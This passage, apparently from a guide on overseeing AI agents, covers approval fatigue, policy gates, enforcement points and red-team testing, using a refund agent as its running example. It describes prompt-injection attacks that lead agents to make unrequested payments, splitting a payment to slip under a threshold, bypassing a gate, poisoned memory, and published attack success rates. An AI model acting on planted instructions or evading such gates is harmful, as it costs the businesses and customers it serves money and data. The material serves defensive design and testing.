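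Software practitioners described similar habits in the survey by Salerno and colleagues. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, but people are unlikely to have exaggerated their carelessness.

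Some users stop the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and uninformative prompts to 31. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. These reports can't show how often such problems happen, because people don't report sessions that go well.

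### Asking about every action or only some

Gartner's third level requires a person to approve every action. Critics of this rule have a good argument, based on the evidence, that it can weaken the review it is meant to ensure. Each request to approve a harmless action takes time, and the reviewer comes to expect that the next one will be harmless too.

An agent can ask for approval only when an action is consequential. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that the agent carry out routine, reversible actions without asking, notify the user of medium-risk ones, and wait for approval before anything irreversible, costly or otherwise high-risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) adds a list of forbidden actions that the system blocks before anyone can approve them. Focusing approval on riskier actions fits the survey by Salerno and colleagues,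 in which 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely.

Under selective approval, whatever decides which actions are consequential will make mistakes. When Anthropic tested its automatic check in March, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic says the check is likely a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. Selective approval can also miss a harmful sequence if each step looks minor, as when the agent copied the invoice rows into a new file.

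Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them pay more attention to each one either. In Yan's study, a second group had a model approve 8 of the 18 actions and decided only on the other 10. They approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the group that saw every prompt, though the difference could be due to chance. A third group set their own rules in advance, received about 11 prompts each, and approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps they assumed their rules had already filtered out the worst actions, but the study can't confirm this.

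Letting users set the rules didn't save much effort. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money, and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most of the decisions they were supposed to make in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could learn the rules from users' behaviour instead, for example by approving web searches automatically for someone who always allows them. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only show that the user is tired. Their caution seems right for anything that moves money or deletes data.

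Selective approval also moves the agent to level 3 for any action that a clerk no longer has to approve. A company that isn't ready for level 3 has to keep approving every action. It can still reduce the number of approval requests by giving the agent fewer cases, or by combining the steps of one complaint into a single request that shows all their effects.

### An illustration of reviewer load

The numbers in this example are invented, except where stated. The retailer's agent prepares 600 refunds a day, and 6 of them are harmful. The 120 refunds that are over $20 or look unusual include 5 of the 6 harmful ones. A clerk who has 12 seconds per refund catches 45% of the harmful ones, and a clerk who has 36 seconds and a better screen catches 75%. These rates are close to what Hossain and colleagues found for the first and last screens they tested.

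| Arrangement | Clerk time per day | Harmful refunds caught | Harmful refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 600 for 12 seconds each | 2 hours | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Review all 600 for 36 seconds each | 6 hours | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Review only the 120 for 36 seconds each | 1.2 hours | 3.75 | 2.25 |

Reviewing only the 120 catches about one more harmful refund a day than rushing through all 600, and takes less time. Carefully reviewing all 600 catches the most, but takes another 4.8 hours a day to stop an average of 0.75 more harmful refunds. Since those refunds are for $20 or less, the extra work saves at most $15 a day. The result would be very different if a small action could do serious harm, such as revealing a customer's address.

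The advantage of selective review depends on the sorting rule. If the rule sent the clerks fewer than 60% of the harmful refunds, they would catch fewer than they do when they rush through every refund.

The catch rates are also probably too high. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, compared with 1 in 100 here, and people tend to be less alert when problems are rare. If the clerks caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop, on average, fewer than one of the five harmful refunds they saw.

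The retailer can measure its own rate by occasionally adding an invented harmful refund to the queue, after making sure the payment system can never pay it. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person examine long runs of approvals. AWS's *Appendix A*, a list of practices for running agents, gives human involvement in critical decisions a risk rating of "High" but managing reviewers' mental load only "Medium". That ranking is hard to defend, since an overloaded reviewer may add very little protection.

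If the clerks miss most of the planted refunds, the retailer should reduce the number of requests per clerk or lower the agent's refund limit, because asking clerks to concentrate harder is unlikely to be enough. It could also take away the agent's power to pay refunds and have clerks enter the larger ones from their own accounts.

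## Enforcing written policy while the agent runs

At level 3, the retailer pays small refunds without a clerk reviewing them, so software has to check them. In runtime enforcement, a component the agent can't change checks each action against policy before the action takes effect. The rules are policy-as-code, which means they are written in a form a program can apply and kept under version control. Level 4 extends these checks to whole workflows and adds ways to detect, stop and repair problems the rules miss.

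### Rules in a document, a prompt and a gate

Suppose the retailer's agent may not refund more than $20 without a clerk's approval. If this rule is only in the staff handbook, it has no effect on the agent. If it is in the agent's prompt, the model will usually follow it. A gate, which is a separate program between the agent and the payment system, blocks any refund over $20 that a clerk hasn't approved, whatever the model has decided.

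*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) measured how well including a policy in the prompt prevents forbidden calls. In the test's threat episodes, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls more than 98% of the time without the policy and between 13% and 15% of the time with it in the prompt. A second model, trained to judge each call against the policy, reduced the rate to about 8%. The prompt is therefore well worth writing, but an attacker can plant the same instruction in a hundred complaints and needs only a few to work.

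In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) makes a similar distinction for Anthropic's coding agent. An instruction in a project file only advises the agent, while permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation constrain it. Many users switch permission checks off, so it also matters who can change a rule. Soldani recommends that companies put their standards in managed settings, which users can't unset.

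Detecting a bad action is much less useful if nothing stops it. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) compared a defence that only logged a warning with one that aborted the action. Attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time with the warning alone and 10.8% when the warning triggered an abort.

### One tool call, from proposal to record

A customer has returned an $18 lamp, and the refund agent wants to pay the money back. With a gate in place, the payment goes through five steps:

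1. The agent proposes the refund by naming the tool, the order, the amount and the card. It has no direct route to the payment system. *OpenKedge* (2026) describes a prototype with this design, in which agents submit proposals instead of calling business systems themselves.
2. The gate classifies the action as a payment. It relies on the tool and the values for this, because the agent's own description might be wrong. In Sure's example of an IT agent, the uncontrolled version treats restarting a production system as an ordinary tool call, while the controlled version classifies it as a change to production.
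3. The gate looks up the facts it needs, such as the price of the lamp, earlier refunds and the day's total, and applies the policy to them. The result is to allow the refund, refuse it or hold it for a person.
4. The payment system carries out the refund only if the gate has allowed it. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a conceptual book without measured results, separates the component that decides from the ones that issue and check the authorisation.
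5. The gate records the request, the facts, the version of the policy, the decision and the outcome.

Companies can write the policy in an existing language such as Cedar, which Amazon Web Services released as open source. *AutoCedar* (2026) explains that a Cedar rule permits or forbids a request based on who makes it, the action requested, the target of that action, and the circumstances. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny". OpenKedge adds a third result, escalation to a person, for rules that its users have marked for human review. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) proposes a similar three-way decision and also checks whether the evidence behind a request is acceptable.

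The gate needs accurate facts to make the right decision. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that accepts facts from tool results and the user's messages, but never from the agent. If a planted note misleads the agent into claiming that a manager has approved a refund, the claim doesn't affect the gate's decision. The refund agent's user is a customer, who may lie, so the retailer should take prices from the order database and approvals from the approval system.

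A rule can become unsafe when a fact it depends on is missing. For example, suppose the rule is "refuse the refund if the customer has had three refunds this month". If the refund history is unavailable, a simple program pays because the condition for refusing isn't met. The rule "pay only if the history shows fewer than three refunds" would stop that payment. In NOMOS, Yu and colleagues prefer this second form for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

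When a gate refuses a call, it should return the rule that applied, so that the agent can ask for a clerk's approval if the rule requires it. If the agent gets only an error, it may keep trying.

### Where to put the check

A company can check an agent's actions inside the agent's own code, at a gateway that handles its tool calls, or in the operating system and network, and the checks in each place miss different things.

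| Where the check runs | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code | The conversation, the documents the agent has read, and calls made through the agent's framework | Anything that bypasses the framework, such as a script that opens its own network connection |
| A tool gateway | The tool, the values, the account and the result, for every agent that uses the gateway | The reason for the request, unless another system supplies it, and any call that takes a different route |
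| The operating system or network | Files, programs and connections, however the agent reaches them | The meaning of an action, since encrypted requests for refunds of $18 and $18,000 look much the same |

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in their system, FORGE. It intercepts tool calls and web requests through hooks in the agent's software, but it can't control a program that writes directly to a network connection. Its guarantee that a forbidden action never runs holds only if every relevant action passes through FORGE and the facts it receives are accurate.

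Some companies check only what goes into an agent and what comes out. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Uber staff, describes such a system for agents that talk to customers. The system blocks requests outside an agent's purpose and checks the final reply, but it doesn't inspect the actions in between. A refund agent could therefore make a bad payment and then send an acceptable message about it.

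The retailer should put the $20 rule at the gateway or in the payment system, where the amount is visible, and use the network to block every other route to the payment provider. Checks in the agent's code can then add information about what the agent has read. To test the network block, an engineer can try to contact the payment provider directly from the agent's machine. If the connection works, an agent that can run code may find a way around the gateway.

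### A $75,000 payment

Sure's example of a $75,000 payment shows how a rule can hold an action without making the agent useless. The vendor is registered, its bank details are on file, and the agent's memory shows an earlier payment to it. The requester has logged in and is allowed to create payment requests. But policy FIN-AP-004 requires a finance approver to agree to any payment above $50,000, and none has agreed to this one.

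The rule might look like this in pseudocode:

```
FIN-AP-004, version 1
when an agent submits a payment:
    if the requester may not create payments:  REFUSE
    if payment.amount <= 50000:                ALLOW
    approval = find a finance approver's approval of this payment
    if approval is missing, expired or used:   HOLD and ask an approver
    if approval.hash != hash(payment):         HOLD and ask an approver
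    mark the approval as used
    ALLOW
```

The threshold and the policy's name come from Sure, but the version number and the detailed checks on the approval are additions for this illustration. The hash is a short code calculated from the payment's details. Like the single-use number for refund approvals, it ties the approval to one exact payment.

On the first attempt, the gate finds no approval and holds the payment. The agent has prepared the payment correctly, but the bank receives no instruction. The earlier payment to the same vendor makes no difference because it isn't one of the rule's conditions. If the approval system is down, the gate also holds the payment because it can't find an approval.

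The gate then writes a receipt, a structured record of the decision.

| Part of the receipt | Entry for the held payment |
|---|---|
| Requester | Identity and role; may create payment requests but not approve those above $50,000 |
| Policy | FIN-AP-004 and its version |
| Condition | Finance approval required above $50,000; none found |
| Request | The payment tool's ID and the hash of the payment |
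| Decision | Held and escalated, with no instruction sent to the bank |
| Time and replay ID | The time of the decision and a number for finding and rerunning it |

After a finance approver agrees, the system replays the request by running the decision again with the new facts. The gate now allows the payment, and a second receipt links this decision to the earlier hold. An auditor can replay the original request without the approval to confirm that the gate still holds it. Audit replays must run only the decision, because rerunning the payment could pay the vendor twice.

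Receipts are more useful than ordinary logs because they show that the check came before the payment. But a payment that bypasses the gate leaves no receipt, so an auditor should start from the bank statement and look for a matching receipt for every payment. A $60,000 payment without one would mean that either the gate failed to record its decision or the payment bypassed the gate.

Sure's before-and-after scores for this example are illustrative, not measured, even though one column is headed "Observed difference". They can't show how much the controls would improve a real finance agent.

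### Turning a policy into working rules

A policy written for people must be translated into rules before a gate can apply it, and the translation can introduce serious errors. Yu and colleagues used a language model to draft rules for NOMOS from the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer. Automatic checks then repaired or rejected 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail ones for structural defects. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a ban on every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that log the user in, so no customer could have logged in. In a separate test without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't function.

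Ordinary software can find many such defects. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) has a language model write Cedar rules, then uses a fixed program to check the syntax and the names of tools and data, and to check for contradictions between rules. Palumbo and colleagues also recommend checking that every requirement in the written policy has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy. These checks are easier if each rule includes the policy sentence it came from, as in NOMOS.

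A rule can pass all these checks and still misstate the policy. A telecom company's policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The translated rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by running the rule on records of earlier conversations. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful ones.

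The retailer can manage its refund rules in the same way as other important software:

1. Store each version with its author, its date and the policy sentence behind it. The agent's account must have no access to these files.
2. Write test cases with the expected decision. For the $20 rule, the gate should allow $20.00, hold $20.01, hold a refund when the order's price is missing, and refuse a second refund for the same lamp. Run all the tests after every change.
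3. Run the new version over last month's requests and look at every decision that differs from the current version's.
4. Run it in shadow mode, where it evaluates live requests and records its decisions without carrying them out.
5. Have someone other than the author approve the release, then apply the new version to a small share of complaints first. Keep the old version ready to restore.

Pal and colleagues used shadow mode at Uber to find legitimate requests that their list of permitted uses had missed. The best time for the retailer to use it is while the agent is still at level 2 and clerks approve every refund. If the gate would refuse a refund that a clerk approves, the rule may be too strict, or the clerk may have made a mistake. If the gate would allow a refund that a clerk refuses, the policy may lack a rule that clerks apply from experience.

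Shadow mode protects nobody, so the existing approvals have to continue. It also can't show what the agent would do after a refusal, because the refusal never reaches the agent. The retailer learns only after release whether the agent asks for approval, gives up or looks for a loophole.

### What published systems achieved

Researchers often test enforcement with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks with planted instructions meant to divert the agent. Tests of three systems on it show that gates can stop most attacks but can also prevent useful work.

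FORGE treats the agent as untrusted and records which messages, documents and tool results could have influenced each action, so its rules can refer to that history. One rule blocks emails to outsiders that carry sensitive data and were influenced by untrusted text, but lets the agent send harmless emails. NOMOS is simpler and uses a fixed set of rules from the company's policy document. Progent uses a language model to write a new policy for each user request, then enforces it with ordinary software. Yu and colleagues ran Progent themselves to compare it with NOMOS.

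| System and tasks | Attack success, without and with enforcement | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, all four types of task | 14.1% → 0.9% | 72.5% → 63.8% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 64.9% → 67.4% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Progent, banking | 46.5% → 5.6% | 64.9% → 52.1% | 79.2% → 62.5% |

The FORGE row isn't comparable with the other two, because Palumbo and colleagues used a different model and gave both versions of their agent an extra defence that repeats the user's request. The drop in ordinary banking tasks for NOMOS could also be chance, since there were only 16. Still, a company should expect some ordinary tasks to fail. NOMOS blocked payment of a genuine bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill, which is also where an attacker would put one.

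Stricter rules can block much more of an agent's ordinary work. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a policy that blocked consequential actions once the agent had read anything untrusted. Attack success fell slightly further, to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. A refund agent under that policy could issue almost no refunds, because every complaint it reads is untrusted. The retailer instead needs rules about where the amount and the card came from.

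In customer service tasks without attackers, enforcement sometimes helps the agent succeed. With FORGE, average success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in a simulated airline, although one model did slightly worse. In a simulated shop, it rose from 86.3% to 87.4%. With NOMOS, the share of changes to airline records that broke the encoded rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, while task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. In retail, that share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, with no significant change in task success.

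*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) offers an explanation for such gains. A forbidden change may leave the records in a state from which the agent can no longer complete the task. If the gate blocks the change, the agent can still try something else. This is encouraging for the refund agent, whose normal work resembles these customer service tasks more than a banking task under attack. But the refund agent also has to read strangers' messages, so the retailer should measure both how well it resists attacks and how many honest refunds it refuses.

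A gate can use another model to judge each call instead of applying fixed rules, but the results are mixed. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a small model acting as judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it intervened in 78% of calls. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without the judge, task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. Yu and colleagues tested a stronger judge and found no significant difference in task success from NOMOS, but runs with the judge took 74% longer. Fixed rules take a tiny fraction of a second to check, so speed isn't a good reason to leave them out.

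FORGE and NOMOS report tests of their own systems on simulated tasks, which are a poor substitute for having outside testers attack the retailer's actual gate.

### What level 4 adds

A gate that checks one call at a time isn't enough for level 4, because a workflow can go wrong even if each call looks acceptable.

Continuous monitoring detects patterns across calls. The retailer might set alarms for a sudden rise in refused calls, several refunds to one card, or a payment without a receipt. A rise in refusals could mean an attack or a mistake in a recent policy release. To investigate, staff need to link a complaint to every action that resulted from it. Soldani notes that Claude Code can export its permission decisions and other events with an identifier for the prompt that led to them. The retailer can do the same by attaching a complaint number to every tool call, receipt and payment.

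A spending limit, such as the retailer's $2,000 a day, has to count payments that are still in progress. Suppose the agent has paid $1,980 and two requests for $18 refunds arrive at the same moment. If the gate checks both against $1,980, it allows both and the total reaches $2,016. The gate should reserve the first $18 before checking the second request. Separate limits for each customer and card would make it harder for one attacker to use up the whole budget.

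Rollback can mean restoring an earlier version of the agent or policy, or undoing what the faulty version did. Restoring the earlier rules takes minutes but doesn't recover refunds already paid. The retailer could hold approved refunds in a queue for an hour before sending them to the bank, so staff can cancel them if an alarm goes off. The policy version on each receipt would show which refunds to examine. Other actions need their own repair steps, which the team should write and test before the agent goes live.

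An emergency stop has to work without the agent's cooperation. It should make the gate refuse all new calls, cancel the queue and revoke the agent's credentials. Stopping a whole workflow leaves some complaints half finished. For example, a customer may have received a refund but no message, or a message promising a refund that the retailer never sent. Staff need a list of these cases and a way to finish them by hand. If the gate fails, payments should stop, because an agent that can pay while its gate is down no longer qualifies for level 4.

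Published defences help little with several of these problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, compared 12 defence systems against ten properties that they consider necessary for an agent platform in production.

| Property | Systems that address it at least partly, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Control over tool use | 11 |
| Isolation of untrusted input | 6 |
| Ability to express detailed policies | 6 |
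| Records for audit | 4 |
| Compatibility with existing systems | 4 |
| Containment while the agent runs | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 |
| Recovery after an incident | 2 |
| Checks on where tools and components come from | 1 |
| Protection of stored memory | 0 |

A false note in the agent's unprotected memory can affect how the agent handles later complaints. If the note prompts a refund, the gate still enforces the $20 limit, but it can't detect a false reason for a refund within that limit. The retailer can avoid this by not letting the agent keep notes. If the agent needs them, the retailer should treat them as untrusted text and record who or what caused each one.

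Chen and colleagues also examined ten benchmarks, and none tested recovery after an attack or how quickly a revoked permission stops working. Their search ended in March 2026, so newer systems such as NOMOS aren't included. A company can't rely on a published score for these controls, so it should practise an emergency stop and a recovery with its own agent before granting level 4.

### Harm the rules allow

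Permitted actions can together produce a forbidden result. In one banking test with NOMOS, the user had only asked a question, but a planted instruction led the agent to send four payments of $10,000. The gate allowed them because the recipient was already in the account's payment history. Yu and colleagues say that preventing this would require a rule that ties each payment to a request for that payment, but they haven't tested such a rule.

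The $50,000 rule has a similar weakness. An agent could split the $75,000 into two payments of $37,500, and the pseudocode above would allow both. The gate could catch this by adding up all payments for the same invoice, as long as the agent can't create invoices. Adding up all payments to the same vendor would also catch the split, but would hold up many routine monthly bills. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which total matters to the business.

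Rules about an action's history can catch other combinations of actions, such as copying confidential invoice rows into a harmless-looking file and then emailing it. FORGE can carry the "sensitive" label from the invoices to the file and on to the email, so its rule blocks the email. This works only if someone has labelled the invoices as sensitive and FORGE observes the copying.

A gate enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a correct one. The simulated airline's policy barred customers from changing basic economy flights but let them upgrade the cabin on the same flights. The rule in NOMOS blocked both changes and upgrades. Yu and colleagues' hand-written rule contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules didn't reveal it. The retailer should have someone who handles complaints every day review the test cases, because an engineer may misread a policy the same way twice.

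Parts of a written policy may have no corresponding rule. NOMOS drew its rules from six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. The 2.6% violation rate covers only the clauses the researchers encoded for checking, so an agent could break another clause without affecting it. A company that reports "99% compliance" should also state how much of its written policy it measured.

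Unclear wording is harder to fix because the engineers may not know what the policy's authors meant. The airline's agents needed the customer's confirmation before changing a booking, but it was unclear whether one yes to a list of three changes counted for all three. Of the changes made without the gate, 66.3% broke the encoded rules if each change needs its own yes, compared with 36.8% if one yes can cover the list. Someone with authority over the policy has to choose which reading applies, preferably before anyone measures compliance.

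Some rules, such as "refund customers who are reasonably dissatisfied", require judgement and can't be turned into simple conditions like "refund items returned within 30 days" without losing their meaning. A model can apply such rules, but it will make mistakes. In Pal and colleagues' benchmark, Uber's system reduced false approvals to 4.7%, from 25.0% with a general-purpose model. That may be good enough to keep an assistant on topic, but not to approve large payments. The retailer can therefore let its refund agent apply the 30-day rule automatically at level 3 and leave claims of reasonable dissatisfaction at level 2, where a clerk decides.

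## Testing by independent red teams and outside assessors

The retailer's engineers can test their gate with refunds of $20.00 and $20.01, but they will mostly look for mistakes they already have in mind. A red team is a group of testers who try to make the agent or its controls fail. It is independent if its members did not build the agent and are not responsible for it. Such a team might find a mistake nobody had written a test for, such as the gate comparing amounts without checking the currency.

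### What to attack at each level

A red team can attack the model's responses, the agent's tools and permissions, the enforcement component, the human approval step and the company's ability to recover. The agent's level determines which of these matter most, and each level also needs the tests for the levels below it.

| Level | Main target | What the red team tries to do | The agent passes if |
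|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Experimental | The sandbox | Reach an outside server or a production system from inside | Nothing outside receives a connection |
| 1 Assisted | The model's responses and its read access | Use planted text to obtain another customer's data or a false answer about returns | The order server refuses other customers' records, and wrong answers stay within the retailer's limit |
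| 2 Supervised | The approval step | Get a payment through without a clerk, or persuade a clerk to approve a harmful one | The payment system refuses every unapproved payment, and clerks catch the required share of harmful ones |
| 3 Controlled | The enforcement component | Bypass the gate, give it false facts, or split a large refund into small ones | No combination of payments exceeds a limit, whatever the model requests |
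| 4 Assured | Recovery | Make the gate fail halfway through a workflow, or plant a false note in the agent's memory | Payments stop, staff receive an alarm, and they can find and repair every unfinished case |

The testers should attack each control separately as well as the whole system. If they only send hostile complaints and the model ignores them all, no forbidden request reaches the gate, so the test doesn't show whether the gate would block one. They should also send forbidden requests straight to the gate, as if an attack on the model had already succeeded.

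Published ladders differ on when to test security. MLCommons (2026), a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, has a ladder for agent products that runs from R0 to R5. R1 tests whether an agent can do its task, and R2 tests whether it stays within its supported tasks. R3 covers confidential information, obedience to the user and unusual circumstances, and R4 covers resistance to attack. This order saves effort during development, because there is little point in attacking an agent that can't do its job. But, as with the Cloud Security Alliance's levels, the refund agent needs the attack test earlier than the ladder places it.

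Sure requires a periodic assurance review at level 4 but doesn't say that outsiders must do it. In its list of practices, AWS gives a risk rating of "High" to penetration testing of agents and "Medium" to both regular red teaming and controlled test environments. The rating for test environments looks too low after the test incidents of summer 2026.

### Who does the testing

In first-party testing, an organisation tests its own agent. In second-party testing, a customer tests a supplier's agent, as the retailer might before buying one. In third-party testing, the tester has no stake in selling or using the agent. A company's own security team is a first party even if it had no part in building the agent. Such a team may be independent enough to test an agent that pays $20 refunds.

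An outside firm can test an agent independently only if it has access to the deployed version of the agent and to its permissions, rules and logs. If the company chooses which records the testers see, they may miss the most important problem. For example, OpenAI reportedly set a one-week scope for the outside review of the Hugging Face breach.

Testers also need time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition in which successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. A team that tests an agent for two days will therefore probably report fewer problems than one that tests the same agent for three weeks.

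The contract should let the testers send their full report to the person accountable for the risk, without edits by the project team. It should also specify what the testers may publish and whom they may warn if they find a flaw in a product that other companies use.

The testers should have no stake in the result. Their fee shouldn't depend on a pass, and they shouldn't sell the product that would fix what they find. Complete independence is rare. Employees of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic co-wrote the competition paper, which ranks their companies' models. The organisers reduced this conflict of interest by hiding the models' names from participants and by giving the full data to government institutes in the UK and the US.

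### A test from scope to retest

An outside test of the refund agent could proceed as follows:

1. Write down claims that the test could disprove. For example, the agent can't refund more than $20 without a clerk or pay out more than $2,000 a day, it can't pay any card except the original one, and it can't open another customer's order.
2. Agree which systems the testers may attack, whom they must not contact and who can stop the test at any hour. Check from inside the test environment that it can't reach the internet.
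3. Copy the live agent, with the same model, permissions and gate, and connect it to a dummy payment system. Record every remaining difference from the live version.
4. Run ordinary complaints. An agent that refuses every refund would resist every attempt to steal money, so the testers need to know how much useful work it does.
5. Send forbidden requests directly to the gate, then cause failures on purpose. Sure suggests outdated documents, poisoned memory, missing approvals, unsafe tool calls and incomplete audit records.
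6. Let the testers attack the whole system and change their approach as they learn. Include the clerks by adding harmful requests to their queue, with the payments blocked.
7. Fix the problems and have the same testers return. They should repeat the successful attacks, try variations, and rerun the ordinary complaints in case a fix now blocks honest customers.

The network check in the second step guards against the kind of mistake that led to several of the test incidents of summer 2026. *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents*, an article in The News, describes another incident at OpenAI, where a misconfiguration by the testing firm Irregular let agents connect to the internet.

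Where possible, software should check the payment records to determine which runs were failures, because the agent's reply to the customer is poor evidence. In most scenarios in the competition, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final message gave the user no sign of it, which participants achieved thousands of times.

Some failures take more judgement to identify. After a joint testing exercise with other government institutes, AISI recommended stress-testing the instructions for any model that grades the results, and having human graders record more than a pass or a fail. It also found that an agent's written reasoning can reveal unsafe behaviour even when the outcome is harmless. For example, the retailer shouldn't count a run as a success if the refund agent tried to pay a stranger and failed only because it mistyped the order number.

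### What to ask for in the report

The manager who sets the agent's level should read the testers' own report, not a summary by the agent's owner. A result of "no critical findings" means little unless the report also answers these questions.

| Question | A useful answer for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| What exactly did they test? | Version numbers for the model, the instructions, the permissions and the gate, all matching the live agent |
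| What did they leave out? | "We did not test complaints by telephone or refunds in other currencies" |
| How hard did they try? | The number of testers, days and attempts for each control, with the number of successes |
| What was the worst result? | An amount of money or a number of customer records |
| Did the retailer's staff notice? | The time between the first harmful action and the first alarm |
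| What is still broken? | Each open problem, with the name of the person who accepted the risk |
| When does the result expire? | A date, and a list of changes that require a retest |

The list of changes should include a new model, since an upgrade alone changed how Anthropic's incident agent behaved.

### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose the testers run 300 ordinary complaints through the agent and find no wrong payment. The agent's true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the probability of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

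(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs, which here gives 3/300, or 1%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If the agent handles 5,000 complaints a day, a 1% failure rate means 50 wrong payments a day. That is an upper bound, and the agent may be making no wrong payments, but 300 clean runs can't rule out a rate just below 1%.

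| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this still allows, at 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 500 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 50 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 5 |
| 15,000 | About 0.02% | About 1 |

A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, or nearly 80 failures a day. If the engineers fix that fault, they need 300 new complaints to claim 1% again. Rerunning the same 300 without a failure isn't enough, because they have now adjusted the agent to those cases.

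The calculation also requires the runs to be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 complaints make 300 runs, but an agent that mishandles one version will probably mishandle the other nine. In the worst case, the test gives no more information than 30 independent runs, and the upper bound is about 10%.

The runs must also be representative. Three hundred complaints from March may include few of the gift returns that arrive in January, so the retailer should draw its sample at random from a full year of complaints. It should also run a separate, larger test for rare cases that could do serious harm.

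### Why attackers break the calculation

Testing an agent on a random sample of complaints can miss the ones an attacker would look for. Suppose one complaint in 10,000 would fool the agent. A random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including one, so the agent would probably pass. But an attacker who finds such a complaint can send it repeatedly, and the agent's failure rate then depends on how often the attacker does so.

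A low success rate per attempt is also limited reassurance, because attackers can try many times. In the competition, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts at the lower rate and about 8 at the higher one. These attempt counts are only illustrations, because real attackers learn from their failures and some targets are much harder than others.

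The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded from its own experiments that tests of agent hijacking need to be adaptive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this work and explains that a defence can stop every attack in an earlier test and still fail against a new one. A fixed set of attacks is useful for confirming that an old weakness hasn't returned, but much less useful for judging whether an attacker could find a new one.

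For deliberate attacks, the retailer should therefore ask how much effort a skilled tester needed and how much money the tester could have taken. The $2,000 daily cap limits that loss without relying on a sample of complaints, and testers can try to bypass it directly.

### What large outside tests found

Public competitions let far more people attack an agent than a company could hire to test it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which participants sent 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks to 22 agents in 44 scenarios. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* discusses a later competition that involved the testing company Gray Swan, several AI developers, and government institutes from the UK and the US.

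In that competition, 464 people attacked 13 models. Eighteen of the 41 scenarios involved agents with business tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, including at least one against every model. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several developers. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all.

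Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. But participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts they submitted succeeded. Both rates are correct, so a red team's report should say what it counted as an attempt.

Under the competition's rules, attackers could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. A stranger writing to the retailer would know much less. However, each attack had only one turn, so attackers couldn't adapt to the agent's replies within a conversation. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on this kind of single-turn vulnerability. That claim seems too strong, because the number of successes was still rising when the competition ended. The models also date from 2025, and most ran with extended reasoning switched off.

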